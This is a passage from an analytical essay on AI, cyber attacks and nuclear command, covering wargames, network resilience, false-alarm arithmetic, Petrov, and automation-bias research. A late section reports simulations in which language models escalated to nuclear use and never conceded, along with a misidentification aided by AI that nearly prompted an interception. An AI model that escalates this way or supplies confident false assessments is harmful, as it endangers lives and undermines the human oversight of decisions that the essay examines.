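Having the cyber weapon made teams bolder in other ways. In the second scenario, 43 teams planned counterforce attacks, which target the enemy's ability to use its nuclear weapons. Twenty relied on the cyber weapon, 19 combined it with other attacks such as air strikes, and only four planned to attack without it. One team intended to hack the command system and then "use conventional attacks to destroy Other Country's nuclear weapons".

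The game provides some evidence for the bottleneck argument's claim that a weak point in nuclear command tempts an enemy to attack. Players who could cut the other side's leaders off from their forces usually did so once the crisis was serious. They exploited a weakness in communications rather than in a person, but isolating a leader is one way to exploit a human bottleneck.

The game may exaggerate the temptation. Schneider and colleagues deliberately described a worst case, a hack unlikely to exist unless a state had built a highly centralised system with few backups. Giving players a card that describes a new weapon also encourages them to use it. The response form included a tick box for "cyber attack on nuclear C3", which may partly explain why just over 30 per cent of the teams without the weapon planned such an attack anyway.

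Players in earlier games were more careful. An article for the Council on Foreign Relations reviewed six games from 2011 to 2016, and in five of them players launched cyber attacks only after conventional weapons had done damage. They were more willing to put nuclear forces on alert than to launch a cyber attack. The newer results show some of the same caution in the first scenario, before the full invasion. In that scenario, 45 per cent of the teams with only the cyber weapon used it, compared with about half that share of the teams that also had a weakness. The weakness seems to have held some teams back at that stage, but not after the invasion.

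Many players chose the hack because they thought it was covert and less likely to cause escalation than bombing, but the other side might not have seen it that way. One team in the same series of games ordered its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons if an enemy successfully attacked its NC3. The teams never played against each other, so nobody found out what would happen if one team hacked an opponent that had given this order.

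### Why vulnerable teams held back

Teams with a weakness in their command system did not rush to use their nuclear weapons before they could lose them. Among players whose teams had a weakness and no cyber weapon, 60 per cent in the first scenario and 48 per cent in the second said the weakness had made them more restrained about nuclear use. No team's written plan gave fear of being hacked as a reason for using nuclear weapons.

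This is good evidence against the simplest version of "use them or lose them", but it is less reassuring about deterrence. Some players held back because they "thought NC3 might be compromised", and one doubted that "our nuclear deterrence was real". An attacker wants this reaction because it makes retaliation less likely, so the vulnerable side's restraint may make the other side more dangerous.

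The game also recorded only one move, with no response from an opponent. It shows whether teams would use nuclear weapons first, but not whether they would retaliate after an attack or what a government would do in its next crisis. Lindsay (2019), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, suggests that a state that discovers it has been hacked may back down, repair its systems and be harder to coerce next time. If so, restraint in the first crisis postpones some of the danger to a later one.

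Group discussion probably helped keep nuclear use rare. One player reported being "overruled and impeached as head of executive" for wanting to use the arsenal, but an American president's advisers have no such power.

Still, players spent hours arguing about a detailed situation, which is a better test than asking people to read a page and answer questions. Of survey respondents given the same material, 73 per cent answered questions about the scenario correctly, compared with 97.5 per cent of players in an online version of the game.

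### Teams that gave up control

Some vulnerable teams tried to make sure that their weapons would still fire if the enemy cut their communications. Schneider and colleagues say that "many teams" turned to predelegation or even automation, but they give no number and no comparison with teams that had no weakness. They quote the plans of four teams:

- One would "emphasize dead hand orders to our strategic nuclear forces" and stress to the enemy that striking first would get its own people killed.
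- Another would "protect our NC3 by disabling to bring to an autonomous level".
- A third would announce that every nuclear site, including submarines, could launch on its own authority if the country suffered a nuclear attack or lost the war.
- The fourth gave lower commanders authority to retaliate against a nuclear attack or a successful attack on NC3, and planned to tell Other State.

These four teams are about 7 per cent of the sixty that had a weakness. That is a minimum, and the true share could be a good deal higher, because the count includes only teams that thought of predelegation or automation themselves and wrote it down. The response form printed in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* listed sixteen actions to tick, including nuclear alert and nuclear attack, but not predelegation or automation. More teams might have chosen these steps if the form had listed them, partly because it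 would have suggested the idea.

It is also unclear how many of these teams wanted a machine to decide. "Autonomous" could describe a computer or a submarine captain who no longer needs an order from the capital. "Dead hand orders" might be instructions to human crews. A player in another session wrote that the weakness had encouraged "devolution and autonomy of nuclear command" and a return to analogue equipment, which suggests little enthusiasm for computers. The fourth team clearly chose predelegation, and the others may have meant the same thing.

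Schneider and colleagues think that players replaced their uncertainty about the hack with a perhaps misplaced certainty in autonomous launch. That may be right, but the plans they quote contain nothing about machines detecting or judging attacks better than people. The players wanted retaliation to survive the loss of communications, and at least three of the four teams wanted the enemy to know that it would. This is the bottleneck argument, which the players seem to have reached without thinking much about whether a machine could be trusted.

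They also seem to have given little thought to false launches. A commander who loses contact with the capital has to guess whether an enemy hacked the network or the equipment broke down. Under the fourth team's orders, that guess could start a nuclear war even though the other side had used no nuclear weapons. The third team's condition, losing the war, is even harder to recognise from inside a submarine and would be harder still to program.

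### Hacking the machine instead

An automated launch system would still have sensors, software and links to the missiles for an enemy to attack.

Lindsay uses the doomsday computer in the film *Dr. Strangelove* to show what a hacker could do. Disconnecting its sensors or blocking its commands would stop it from retaliating. A nihilist could set it off on purpose, and a clumsy spy could do so by accident. A very skilled attacker might trigger just enough bombs to ruin the machine's owner and escape unharmed. Both sides of the debate accept that hacking is possible. A War on the Rocks article argues that automation can strengthen nuclear threats, but it also warns that hackers might use such a system to start a war between their enemies or to weaken a country's second strike.

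A hack that disables a machine is especially dangerous if the owner doesn't know about it. An attacker can't reveal the hack to frighten the victim into yielding, because the victim would then repair the system. Lindsay calls this general difficulty the "cyber commitment problem". The victim therefore stands firm, believing its deterrent works, while the attacker knows it doesn't. Lindsay lists 21 ways hacking could lead to nuclear escalation and considers this one the most dangerous, because even clear-thinking leaders could end up at war.

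Automation could widen this gap. In the earlier example, replacing a vulnerable leader with a machine raised the chance of retaliation from 0.07 to 0.86. If an enemy secretly disabled the machine, the enemy would believe the chance was zero, while the owner would still believe it was 0.86 and might have given up the power to back down. The vulnerable players at least knew they had a problem, and many became more careful.

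In 2019 Lindsay thought that such attacks would be extremely difficult. Stuxnet, the American and Israeli computer sabotage of Iran's uranium enrichment, took years to prepare, and a working nuclear command system should be a much harder target. The attacker has to learn both how the equipment works and how the people around it would improvise when it failed. Full automation would make the second task easier, because an enemy could steal a copy of the software and practise against it, which it could not do with a duty officer who might become suspicious.

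### How many hits a network can take

Schneider (2026), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, argues that the harm a hack can do depends mainly on the shape of the network. The argument draws on percolation theory, the mathematics of how networks break apart as they lose nodes (points that send, receive or relay messages) or links. Every network has a threshold of losses beyond which the damage is no longer local and the surviving parts cannot reach one another.

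Nine posts that need to pass on a launch order could form a star-shaped network or a grid. In the star, one central post has a link to each of the other eight, for a total of eight links. In the grid, the posts form three rows of three, and each has a link to its neighbours above, below and to either side, for a total of twelve links.

| Posts the enemy disables, choosing the worst ones | Largest group still connected: star | Largest group still connected: grid |
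|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 9 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 |
| 2 | 1 | 6 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 |

A single attack on the central post destroys the star network, while destroying the grid takes four attacks. Ordinary breakdowns might never reveal this difference. When one of the star's nine posts fails at random, it is an outer post eight times out of nine, and the rest keep working. The star could therefore look reliable for years before an enemy attacked its center.

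The difference matters for crisis stability because an attacker who must disable more posts is less certain of preventing retaliation. Suppose that an enemy is 95 per cent sure of disabling any one post, and that each post uses different equipment, so each attack can fail separately. As in the earlier example, if an order gets through, there is a 0.8 chance that the leader chooses to fire and a 0.9 chance that the weapons work. Against the star, where the enemy needs to disable only one post, it puts the chance of retaliation at 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 0.04. That is below the earlier threshold of 0.10, so the enemy strikes. Against the grid, it must disable four posts, and the chance that all four attacks succeed is 0.95⁴, or about 81 per cent. The chance of retaliation rises to about 0.13, so the enemy waits.

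But if all the posts run the same software, one flaw may disable them all, and the chance of retaliation falls back to 0.04. Schneider warns about shared computer chips, navigation systems and suppliers for this reason. Identical launch computers would have the same problem, even if they were spread across many bunkers.

### Where the hubs are

The United States once depended on a few satellites for early warning, but it now has many sensors in space, in the air, on the ground and under water, so hacking one achieves little. However, the data from all these sensors go to a small number of processing centres. Schneider thinks an enemy able to blind those centres would have a strong reason to strike first.

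An automated launch system would be another such centre, since it would receive warnings and send out launch orders. A government could install several to avoid a single point of failure, but each one would be another machine that could launch by mistake.

Schneider worries more about hackers who change a system's data than about those who shut the system down. Changing data is probably easier and may lead to accidental nuclear use. In an interview published as Texas National Security Review's *The Balance of Control and Vulnerability* (2026), she recalled being a young American officer in South Korea in the early 2000s. Her job was to watch a screen and call the general if North Korea seemed to be attacking. When a track appeared to be heading south, a more experienced colleague told her to ignore it, because only a few sensors were working at that hour and they tended to fail in familiar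 ways. This meant she could distrust that part of the picture and keep using the rest.

Schneider doubts that she could do this with today's much larger mix of sensors, and said she would "either believe everything" or "believe nothing". This is a problem for human control as well as for automation, because a president whose warning comes from a hacked processing centre may be no better informed than a computer. But software can compare sensors and discard readings that don't fit, and Schneider thinks this makes it hard to distort the picture by hacking a few of them. The weak point is where the software combines the data. A person can still look for evidence elsewhere, for example by telephoning a radar station, if there is time and a source that does not pass through the same centre.

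### More links, the same decision-makers

Schneider and colleagues recommend making networks harder to break, with fewer central hubs and more routes between the people who control the weapons. An enemy that can't be confident a hack will work has less reason to try one, and the leaders it hoped to cut off can keep the decision to use nuclear weapons for themselves.

Command can't be spread out like the internet, because every extra post that can issue a launch order is another place from which someone could issue one without authority. In the interview with Texas National Security Review, Schneider suggested keeping the number of trusted posts small but giving them many different kinds of link, such as satellites and line-of-sight radio. In the calculation, four independent links give a president the same protection as the grid, without giving anyone else the power to start a war. Underground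 cables are the most secure kind of link, according to her article, but they work only if the leader can reach one end.

If a government can't add routes, it can protect the few it has against physical and cyber attack. Schneider considers this cheaper but less safe, because nobody can prove that the defenders will always win. She also recommends manual procedures for people to use when they stop trusting the computers.

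Extra links take money and training, and they give a hacker more places to insert false information. Many would also carry ordinary military traffic, so an enemy fighting a conventional war might attack them without meaning to threaten the nuclear forces. Schneider concludes that a dense network shared with conventional forces reduces the incentive for a deliberate first strike but carries the highest risk of accidental use. A dense network reserved for nuclear forces would be the safest against hacking but also the most expensive and least efficient.

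However, the wargame suggests that attackers may be too confident in their hacking for extra links to deter them. The cards gave the cyber weapon a high but not certain chance of success, yet most of the teams that had it relied on it. If an enemy is 99 per cent sure of breaking each link, four links raise its estimate of the chance of retaliation only to about 0.03, and it would take fifteen to pass the threshold of 0.10. Extra links therefore deter a realistic attacker much better than an overconfident one. Automation has the same problem, since an enemy that sure of its hackers may believe that they can disable the machine too.

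However, a government can show that it has several kinds of link without revealing how to break them, for instance by using them openly in exercises. This is easier than proving that a secret launch program works.

Communication links don't help if the leader is dead or too frightened to retaliate, and any successors need links of their own. Someone also has to be responsible for the network as a whole. Schneider said that each American weapon system has to meet its own cybersecurity requirements, but she wondered whose job it was to check how the systems connect.

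## Whether machines can be trusted to judge an attack warning

The wargame teams that loosened control of their weapons wanted retaliation to survive a hack. They did not claim in their plans that a machine would recognise an attack better than a person. Other writers do claim this, though usually in a modest form, where software improves the warning and a person still decides. They have a good case when it comes to spotting missiles, but deciding what a launch means, or whether an alarm is real, is much harder to hand over to a machine.

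### The case for better warning

Nuclear policy specialists Jessica Cox and Heather Williams made an early case in *The Unavoidable Technology* (2021) that AI could steady nuclear crises by giving leaders better information and more time. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (2024), Scharre and Depp similarly argued that AI could reduce nuclear risk by improving detection and making second-strike forces more resilient, provided that designers combined a machine's speed and precision with a person's flexibility.

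Agahi describes how software could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of earlier launches, then check the result against other sensors. The software could also look for odd patterns in a sensor's own readings, so that operators learn the equipment is faulty before they treat its output as an attack. This second use may be more valuable, because technical failures caused several past false alarms, including American ones in 1979 and 1980.

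Software ought to be good at both jobs. Satellites have recorded launches of test missiles and space rockets for decades, so engineers have real examples to train it on. It could also save more than the roughly three minutes that instant software would cut from Blair's timeline, because the president has nothing to decide if operators can show within two minutes that an alarm is false.

Much depends on the proviso about human judgement. Scharre, who co-wrote the 2024 article, argued in the 2025 PONI debate against giving software even an advisory role. The debate format may explain that position, or it may reflect a change of mind. When Scharre and Depp returned to the subject in 2026, they singled out diplomatic progress, namely China's agreement with the United States that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons. Horowitz's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*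 (2026) concludes that militaries are at too early a stage for anyone to measure whether AI makes warning better or worse.

### What an alarm is worth

Suppose the chance of a nuclear attack on any given day is 1 in 10,000. A warning system detects 99 per cent of attacks and raises a false alarm on one attack-free day in 1,000. Over a million days, there would be 100 attacks, and the system would detect 99 of them. It would also raise about 1,000 false alarms. Although the system sounds extremely accurate, only 99 of its 1,099 alarms, or 9 per cent, would be real.

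In general, if a is the chance of an attack, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the chance that an alarm is real is

a × d / (a × d + (1 − a) × f)

The table changes one thing at a time.

| Change to the example | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|
| None | 9% |
| The system detects every attack | 9% |
| False alarms fall to one day in 100,000 | 91% |
| The daily chance of attack is one in a million | 0.1% |
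| The daily chance of attack is one in 100 | 91% |
| Two fully independent systems both raise the alarm | 99% |
| The same, but one in ten of the first system's false alarms also sets off the second | 50% |

Better detection barely helps, because the system was already catching nearly every attack, but cutting false alarms by a factor of a hundred makes a warning much more likely to be real. Reducing false alarms is the strongest argument for using AI in early warning, and Northrop Grumman's software is meant to do this by filtering out false missile tracks.

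But the chance of attack matters just as much, and no sensor measures it. A daily chance of one in 10,000 is far too high for ordinary times, since it would mean an attack every 27 years on average. An alarm that is almost certainly false on a quiet day is probably real in the worst week of a confrontation. Whoever interprets it has to judge the political situation and allow for the extra jamming, unusual flights and nervous crews that a crisis produces. If those raised the false-alarm rate to one day in 100, the probability that an alarm in a severe crisis is real would fall from 91 per cent to 50.

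A machine that automatically launched on every alarm in the original example would start a nuclear war by mistake about every three years. Under the earlier break-even calculation, a machine that is always on could make only about one false launch in 1.2 million days, so its false-alarm rate would have to be about 1,200 times lower.

Nobody could confirm a daily false-alarm rate as low as one in 1.2 million by watching the machine work. If a system runs for n days without a false alarm, we can be 95 per cent confident only that its daily rate is below about 3/n. Confirming the rate would therefore take 3.6 million days without a false alarm, or nearly 10,000 years. Engineers can simulate millions of days instead, but the accuracy of the result then depends on the accuracy of the simulation.

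### Training for an event that has never happened

Horowitz thinks warning software is more likely to contain an undetected flaw because engineers have only simulated attacks to train it on. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* adds that researchers have long found it very hard to make AI systems robust against people who try to fool them.

There is plenty of data on what a missile looks like when it leaves the ground, but none on the first ten minutes of a nuclear war, with satellites blinded, radars under attack and hundreds of objects in the air. The enemy also chooses what the sensors will detect. An attacker who knows that the software was trained on test launches will try to make a real attack look different from them, while someone who wants to provoke a war will imitate test launches as closely as possible. An error rate measured on ordinary days is little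 help in predicting how the software will perform in either case.

Agahi notes that software may be good at detecting missiles and still lack the political and military context to tell whether a launch is an attack. Engineers could give it diplomatic cables and news reports, but someone would have to decide how much weight to give these against radar data, with no real attacks to test that decision against.

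Horowitz also gives reasons not to exaggerate the danger. Militaries want their systems to work, and they test them strictly. In the American military, the difficulty of validating AI in critical systems is a major obstacle to adopting it, and leaders generally dislike limiting their own options. This seems right for a country that is sure its forces would survive an attack. Horowitz accepts that a military that feared decapitation might, in theory, be more willing to automate its warning fully. So the states with the most to gain under the bottleneck argument are also the ones most likely to trust a machine before anyone has shown that it is reliable.

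### What Petrov could and could not have done

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, computers in Serpukhov-15, a bunker near Moscow, reported that the United States had launched an intercontinental missile, and then four more. The officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the warnings were false. The satellites of the Soviet Oko warning system had detected sunlight on high clouds at an angle that made it look like rocket plumes.

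Petrov later explained that five missiles made no sense to him because he had learned in training that an American first strike would be massive. He also did not fully trust the satellite system, which was new. Ground radars still showed nothing after several minutes, but they could not see beyond the horizon, so this was weak evidence at first.

Petrov's job was to watch the satellite network and warn his superiors, and he had no authority to launch anything. Accounts differ on what he told them. In Horowitz's version he reported a malfunction, while Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, writes that he decided not to alert them.

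Accounts also differ on what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed the attack. Some say that Soviet strategy required an immediate counter-attack on warning. Under the procedure that Podvig describes, the leaders would have waited for explosions before ordering a launch, and there would have been none. If Podvig is right, Petrov's judgement was not the last safeguard against a false alarm starting a nuclear war. It still mattered a lot because relations were terrible. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, killing 269 people. Oleg Kalugin, a former KGB general, thought the danger was that Soviet leaders would expect an American attack and decide to strike first.

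Petrov's reasoning about the number of missiles fits into the earlier formula. Suppose an alarm has a 9 per cent chance of being real before the missiles are counted. If only one real attack in 100 would begin with five missiles, but half of all false alarms would show five, then the chance that a five-missile alarm is real drops to about 0.2 per cent.

A programmer could easily write Petrov's rule of dismissing small attacks into software, and it would have worked that night. But an enemy that obtained the software could plan a small attack to get past the rule, whereas it could only guess what a particular officer would think. Five missiles might be enough to destroy a capital and its command posts, which is the attack that an automated launch system is supposed to deter.

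The episode also partly supports the case for better machines. Engineers dealt with the fault by checking the readings against a satellite in a different orbit, which software can do on every alarm without fatigue or fear. Petrov doubted the warning partly because the equipment was new, and an officer who had worked for ten years with a system that had never been wrong might have believed it.

### A computer model of Soviet fear

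The KGB was meanwhile trying to predict an American attack long before any missile was launched. Under Operation RYAN, which was running by May 1981, agents abroad watched for changes in the routines of the officials and technicians who would carry out a nuclear strike.

According to a 1990 review by the American president's intelligence advisory board, declassified in 2015, RYAN used a KGB computer model that weighed some 40,000 military, political and economic factors and expressed Soviet strength as a percentage of American strength. Soviet analysts considered a score of 60 or 70 safe and anything below about 40 dangerous. By 1984 the score had reportedly fallen to 45.

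Frightened people had chosen what went into the number, so it was less objective than it looked. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who was spying for Britain, recalled that agents in London reported alarming signs because Moscow had asked for them, even when the agents did not believe what they were reporting. Moscow then took the reports as evidence. More data and a faster computer would not have fixed this, because the agents were looking for the wrong things.

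RYAN controlled no weapons, and it is unclear how much its score influenced Soviet leaders. RYAN is the closest historical example of using a machine to supply the political context that satellites lack, and it made that context worse.

### How people treat a machine's advice

If neither people nor machines are good enough alone, the obvious answer is to use both. A person can then catch the machine's mistakes, as long as that person doesn't simply accept whatever the machine reports. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested how often people do this. (Lauren Kahn is a policy researcher and should not be confused with Herman Kahn of the doomsday machine.)

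Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had to identify an aircraft as their own side's or the enemy's from features such as the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten real rounds, in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had seven or ten seconds to look at it. In most rounds, after giving a first answer, they received advice from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either thoroughly tested or still in testing, and randomly varied whether the advice was right. Control rounds included no advice.

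People changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. Those who knew least about AI were slightly wary of it. Their chance of switching after AI advice was about 20 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for people with a moderate background in AI and 16 per cent for those with the most. People seem to defer more readily when they know a little about AI and to be more selective when they know more. But few participants knew much about AI, and only 25 answered both factual questions about it correctly.

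Switching is not always a mistake, since the adviser was often right. A follow-up study, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Lauren Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), separated correct switches from mistaken ones. It gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the original sample who were of similar age and had been to university.

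| Easier rounds with AI advice | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of all rounds counted | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Followed wrong advice, estimated for rounds where the advice was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Rejected correct advice, as a share of all rounds counted | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The cadets were about half as likely to be misled. They also sensibly changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser, human or AI, had been thoroughly tested. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes that training can make human control work, but the study can't show that training caused the difference, because the cadets had done much better in the practice rounds (77 per cent correct against 52) and took the test three years later, after chatbots had become familiar.

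Both groups made the opposite mistake much more often, sticking with a wrong answer when the AI was right. In a military example from 1988, the combat system on the USS *Vincennes* correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian, according to Kahn and colleagues, but the crew overrode it and shot the airliner down.

Adding a person to a warning system therefore makes its alarms more reliable but causes it to miss more attacks. Suppose that an officer checks every alarm in the earlier example, passing on one in five false alarms and wrongly dismissing three in ten real ones. An alarm that reaches the president is then 26 per cent likely to be real, up from 9 per cent, but the system misses 31 per cent of attacks, up from 1 per cent. The missed attacks would be a serious problem for deterrence if retaliation depended on the alarm, but a country whose submarines can retaliate later can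 tolerate missing it.

Identifying aircraft from a drawing is very different from judging a nuclear alert, and nobody in the experiment faced any consequences. The advice in the experiment was also wrong often enough to give participants a reason to stay alert, whereas good warning software might be wrong only once in an officer's career, when the stakes are highest. Earlier research, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people are more likely to miss an automated system's errors when the system is consistently very accurate.

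### Language models in simulated crises

The software in a warning system would probably be a narrow program that sorts sensor data. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, are more likely to be used in planning and intelligence, where they could summarise a crisis or suggest responses. Several researchers tested them in that role in 2026.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. All three models now have successors. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The thirty possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The simulation had a small chance of replacing a model's choice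 with a more aggressive one, and it informed only that side of the accident.

Tactical nuclear weapons, meant for use on or near a battlefield, went off in 95 per cent of the games.

| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Games in which it reached threats of strategic strikes | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
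| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14%, both times through a simulated accident |

None of the models chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing badly. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated in only 25 per cent of cases. The human teams in Schneider's wargame used nuclear weapons far less often than the models did, in about 8 per cent of the more severe scenarios and in none of the milder ones. The games were too different for an exact comparison, and Payne's simulation encouraged the models to win by scoring territory and, in some prompts, telling them to press their advantage.

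The effect of deadlines matters most for early warning. In open-ended games, GPT-5.2 was so restrained that it lost every match against the other models, and it used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games. In games with a fixed last turn, it used them in every game and won three-quarters of its matches. Payne notes that the deadline games also had different stories, so the deadline may not be the whole cause. Still, a president with ten minutes to decide also faces a deadline, and a tester who had seen only the open-ended games would have called this model safe.

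Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, used a simpler test with many more questions. They put 151 scenarios to eight American and Chinese models, varying the country and the wording, and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, a model could choose to do nothing, to threaten or use conventional force, or to threaten or use nuclear weapons. The share of answers that chose a nuclear option ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models, and nearly all of GLM's nuclear choices were threats.

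The same model often gave different answers to the same question, and all five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. The researchers caused some of this variation by shuffling the order of the options and using a setting that lets answers vary. An operator could make a model more repeatable, but that would only hide its sensitivity to small changes. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. This might be sensible or might be a stereotype from their training data, and the results can't show which because the benchmark has no correct answers. Touchent's *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

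Payne writes that no one proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions, and these results are not evidence about missile-tracking software. They do count against the broader argument for trusting machines, which is that machines choose responses better because they are not afraid. Payne suggests that fear may be part of why no one has used nuclear weapons since 1945.

### A false report about a Chinese ship

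CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), published in September 2026, describes a case in which people acted on a machine's mistake. During the war with Iran that spring, an intelligence report circulated across the American military warning that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme, and American forces prepared to intercept it. An analyst using AI had misidentified the cargo, according to The Straits Times' summary of CNN's account, *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). Keating adds that military aircraft were already in the air when someone found the error, and that one of CNN's sources believed the incident "almost started a war".

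The story relies on four anonymous sources, and how the analyst used the AI and who caught the mistake are not publicly known. The AI may have invented the claim, or the analyst may have misread a reasonable answer. Jacquelyn Schneider, who led the wargame on hacking, told Keating that there were always bad intelligence officers who didn't question where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident in an assessment and harder to see what it is based on.

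Nominal human control made no difference for a while. A person wrote the report, others read it, and commanders gave the orders, but everyone after the analyst was deciding how to respond to a nuclear cargo that did not exist. Someone eventually stopped the operation, and a ship moves slowly enough to allow time for that. The same mistake about a missile would have had to be discovered within about fifteen minutes.

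A person really decides only if he or she would probably notice if the machine were wrong. That requires a source of information that does not pass through the same software, enough time to consult it, and permission to say no. Petrov had some of each: a theory of how the Americans would attack, a few minutes, and a post in which he could call an alarm false, though a superior later reprimanded him for not keeping the log. A president who sees one assessment on one screen has the authority to reject it but little of the independent information or time needed to judge it.

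Accounts differ on how often people in wartime meet this standard. Keating cites reports that Israeli personnel in Gaza acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, a targeting system that reportedly made errors as much as 10 per cent of the time. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong, and that the results reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. If so, people made the most important decision in advance, when they set that threshold. Similarly, whoever sets the confidence level at which nuclear warning software alerts the president would be making part of the president's decision in advance.

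### Promises of human control

According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The promises differ considerably in what they cover.

The United States made the widest commitment in its 2022 nuclear policy review, promising to keep a human "in the loop" at every step critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. That year it also made a similar commitment with Britain and France, in a paper for the conference reviewing the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Congress later called for keeping a human in the loop in section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for 2025. AI Frontiers treats this as a legal barrier to autonomous launch but concedes that governments can change laws or ignore them.

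The agreement between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in November 2024 is narrower, covering the authority to use nuclear weapons but not the software used to inform a leader about a possible attack. Lowther and McGiffin's automatic mode would violate it. The Soviet Perimeter system would be consistent with it if duty officers really did make the last decision. So would a system in which an AI produced the warning, the assessment and the recommended response, and a president had two minutes to approve the response.

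This is why the word "informing" in the American promise matters, and AI is already making that part of the promise harder to keep. In March 2026, the head of STRATCOM said that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission, helping to interpret vast streams of data. Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, a non-profit group in Washington, quotes the remark in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). This use of AI doesn't necessarily break the promise, but outsiders can't tell which of those interpretations are critical to informing the president, or whether a person could do the same work if the software failed. Kimball worries that speed will erode human oversight of the plans as well as the final decision.

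Several proposals in 2026 were meant to make the promises more concrete. *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026), published in the Arms Control Association's journal, argued that cooperative agreements must turn the broad principle into operational safeguards. *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, also from the association, urged Donald Trump and Xi Jinping to open high-level talks on reducing nuclear risk and on rules for AI in nuclear weapons systems. Horowitz suggests agreements on human involvement in early warning, and a system for sharing information about incidents with autonomous systems, modelled on the Cold War agreement that helped American and Soviet ships avoid collisions.

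The evidence on Petrov, automation bias and the Chinese ship suggests two measures that such safeguards might include. A government could require that at least one source of warning reach the president without passing through the main software. It could also include false machine assessments in exercises and record how often officers reject them, which would show whether the officers were using their own judgment. A rival could not verify the results, but the government would learn something about its own system, as it would from the fail-safe reviews that the Nuclear Threat Initiative recommends.

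All these safeguards work only if the person is alive and can be reached. Under a promise of human control, a launch still depends on that person, so a government that fears an enemy will kill its leaders has a reason to break the promise, or to keep it in public while secretly building a machine to make the decision. Submarines and spare command posts reduce that fear, and may do more to keep people in charge than another declaration would.

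## Why organisations fail with nuclear weapons

A president deciding whether to launch depends on thousands of people who test software, maintain radars, move warheads and pass on messages. A promise to keep the final decision under human control does not prevent the mistakes these people make earlier. Accident researchers disagree about how far good management can prevent such mistakes.

### Perrow's normal accidents

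In *Normal Accidents* (1999, first published in 1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow built a theory around the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open, and an indicator light led the operators to think it had closed. Cooling water drained out of the reactor, but other instruments seemed to show that there was too much of it. The operators cut back the emergency supply, as they had learned in training, and more than half of the core melted.

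In an encyclopedia entry, *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow counts four failures that day. Three of them had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. Staff could easily have handled any one of them on its own. About two hours into the accident, someone who had just arrived saw what the others had missed, and the rest of the core survived.

Perrow's explanation rests on two properties of a system, interactive complexity and tight coupling. A system is interactively complex if its parts can affect one another in ways designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see. An assembly line has little interactive complexity, because a fault halfway along does not interact with one near the end. A chemical plant that uses waste heat from one process to warm another has much more. A system is tightly coupled if each step follows the last within a fixed time, with little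 slack and few substitutes if something goes wrong.

Perrow worried about systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, where small failures combine unexpectedly and spread before anyone understands them. He called such accidents "normal" because they are built into the system, although they may be very rare. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, so engineers understand why it fails even if they cannot stop it. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so someone can replace an absent teacher and a dean can reverse a bad decision.

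Nuclear warning is complex. In 1981 NORAD's main system had 84 computers running over ten million software instructions, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by GAO, Congress's auditor. Nuclear warning also has very little slack, because missiles can arrive within minutes.

Perrow also saw a conflict over who should control a system that is both tightly coupled and complex. Tight coupling calls for central control, since only people at the top can see the whole system and respond in time, but the operators closest to a small fault are the most likely to understand it, so complexity calls for local control. Nuclear command needs both, because a president may have only minutes to decide, and a radar operator may be the only person who knows the radar is behaving oddly. Perrow found no clear solution apart from expensive redesign, and thought societies should abandon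 or sharply cut back some of the most dangerous systems.

### The high-reliability school

Other researchers, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, thought this too gloomy. They studied organisations that do dangerous work with few accidents, and asked what those organisations do right. *High reliability organizations* (2019) lists the school's main conditions for safety:

- several independent channels for communication, decisions and action
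- authority for the people closest to a danger to respond to it
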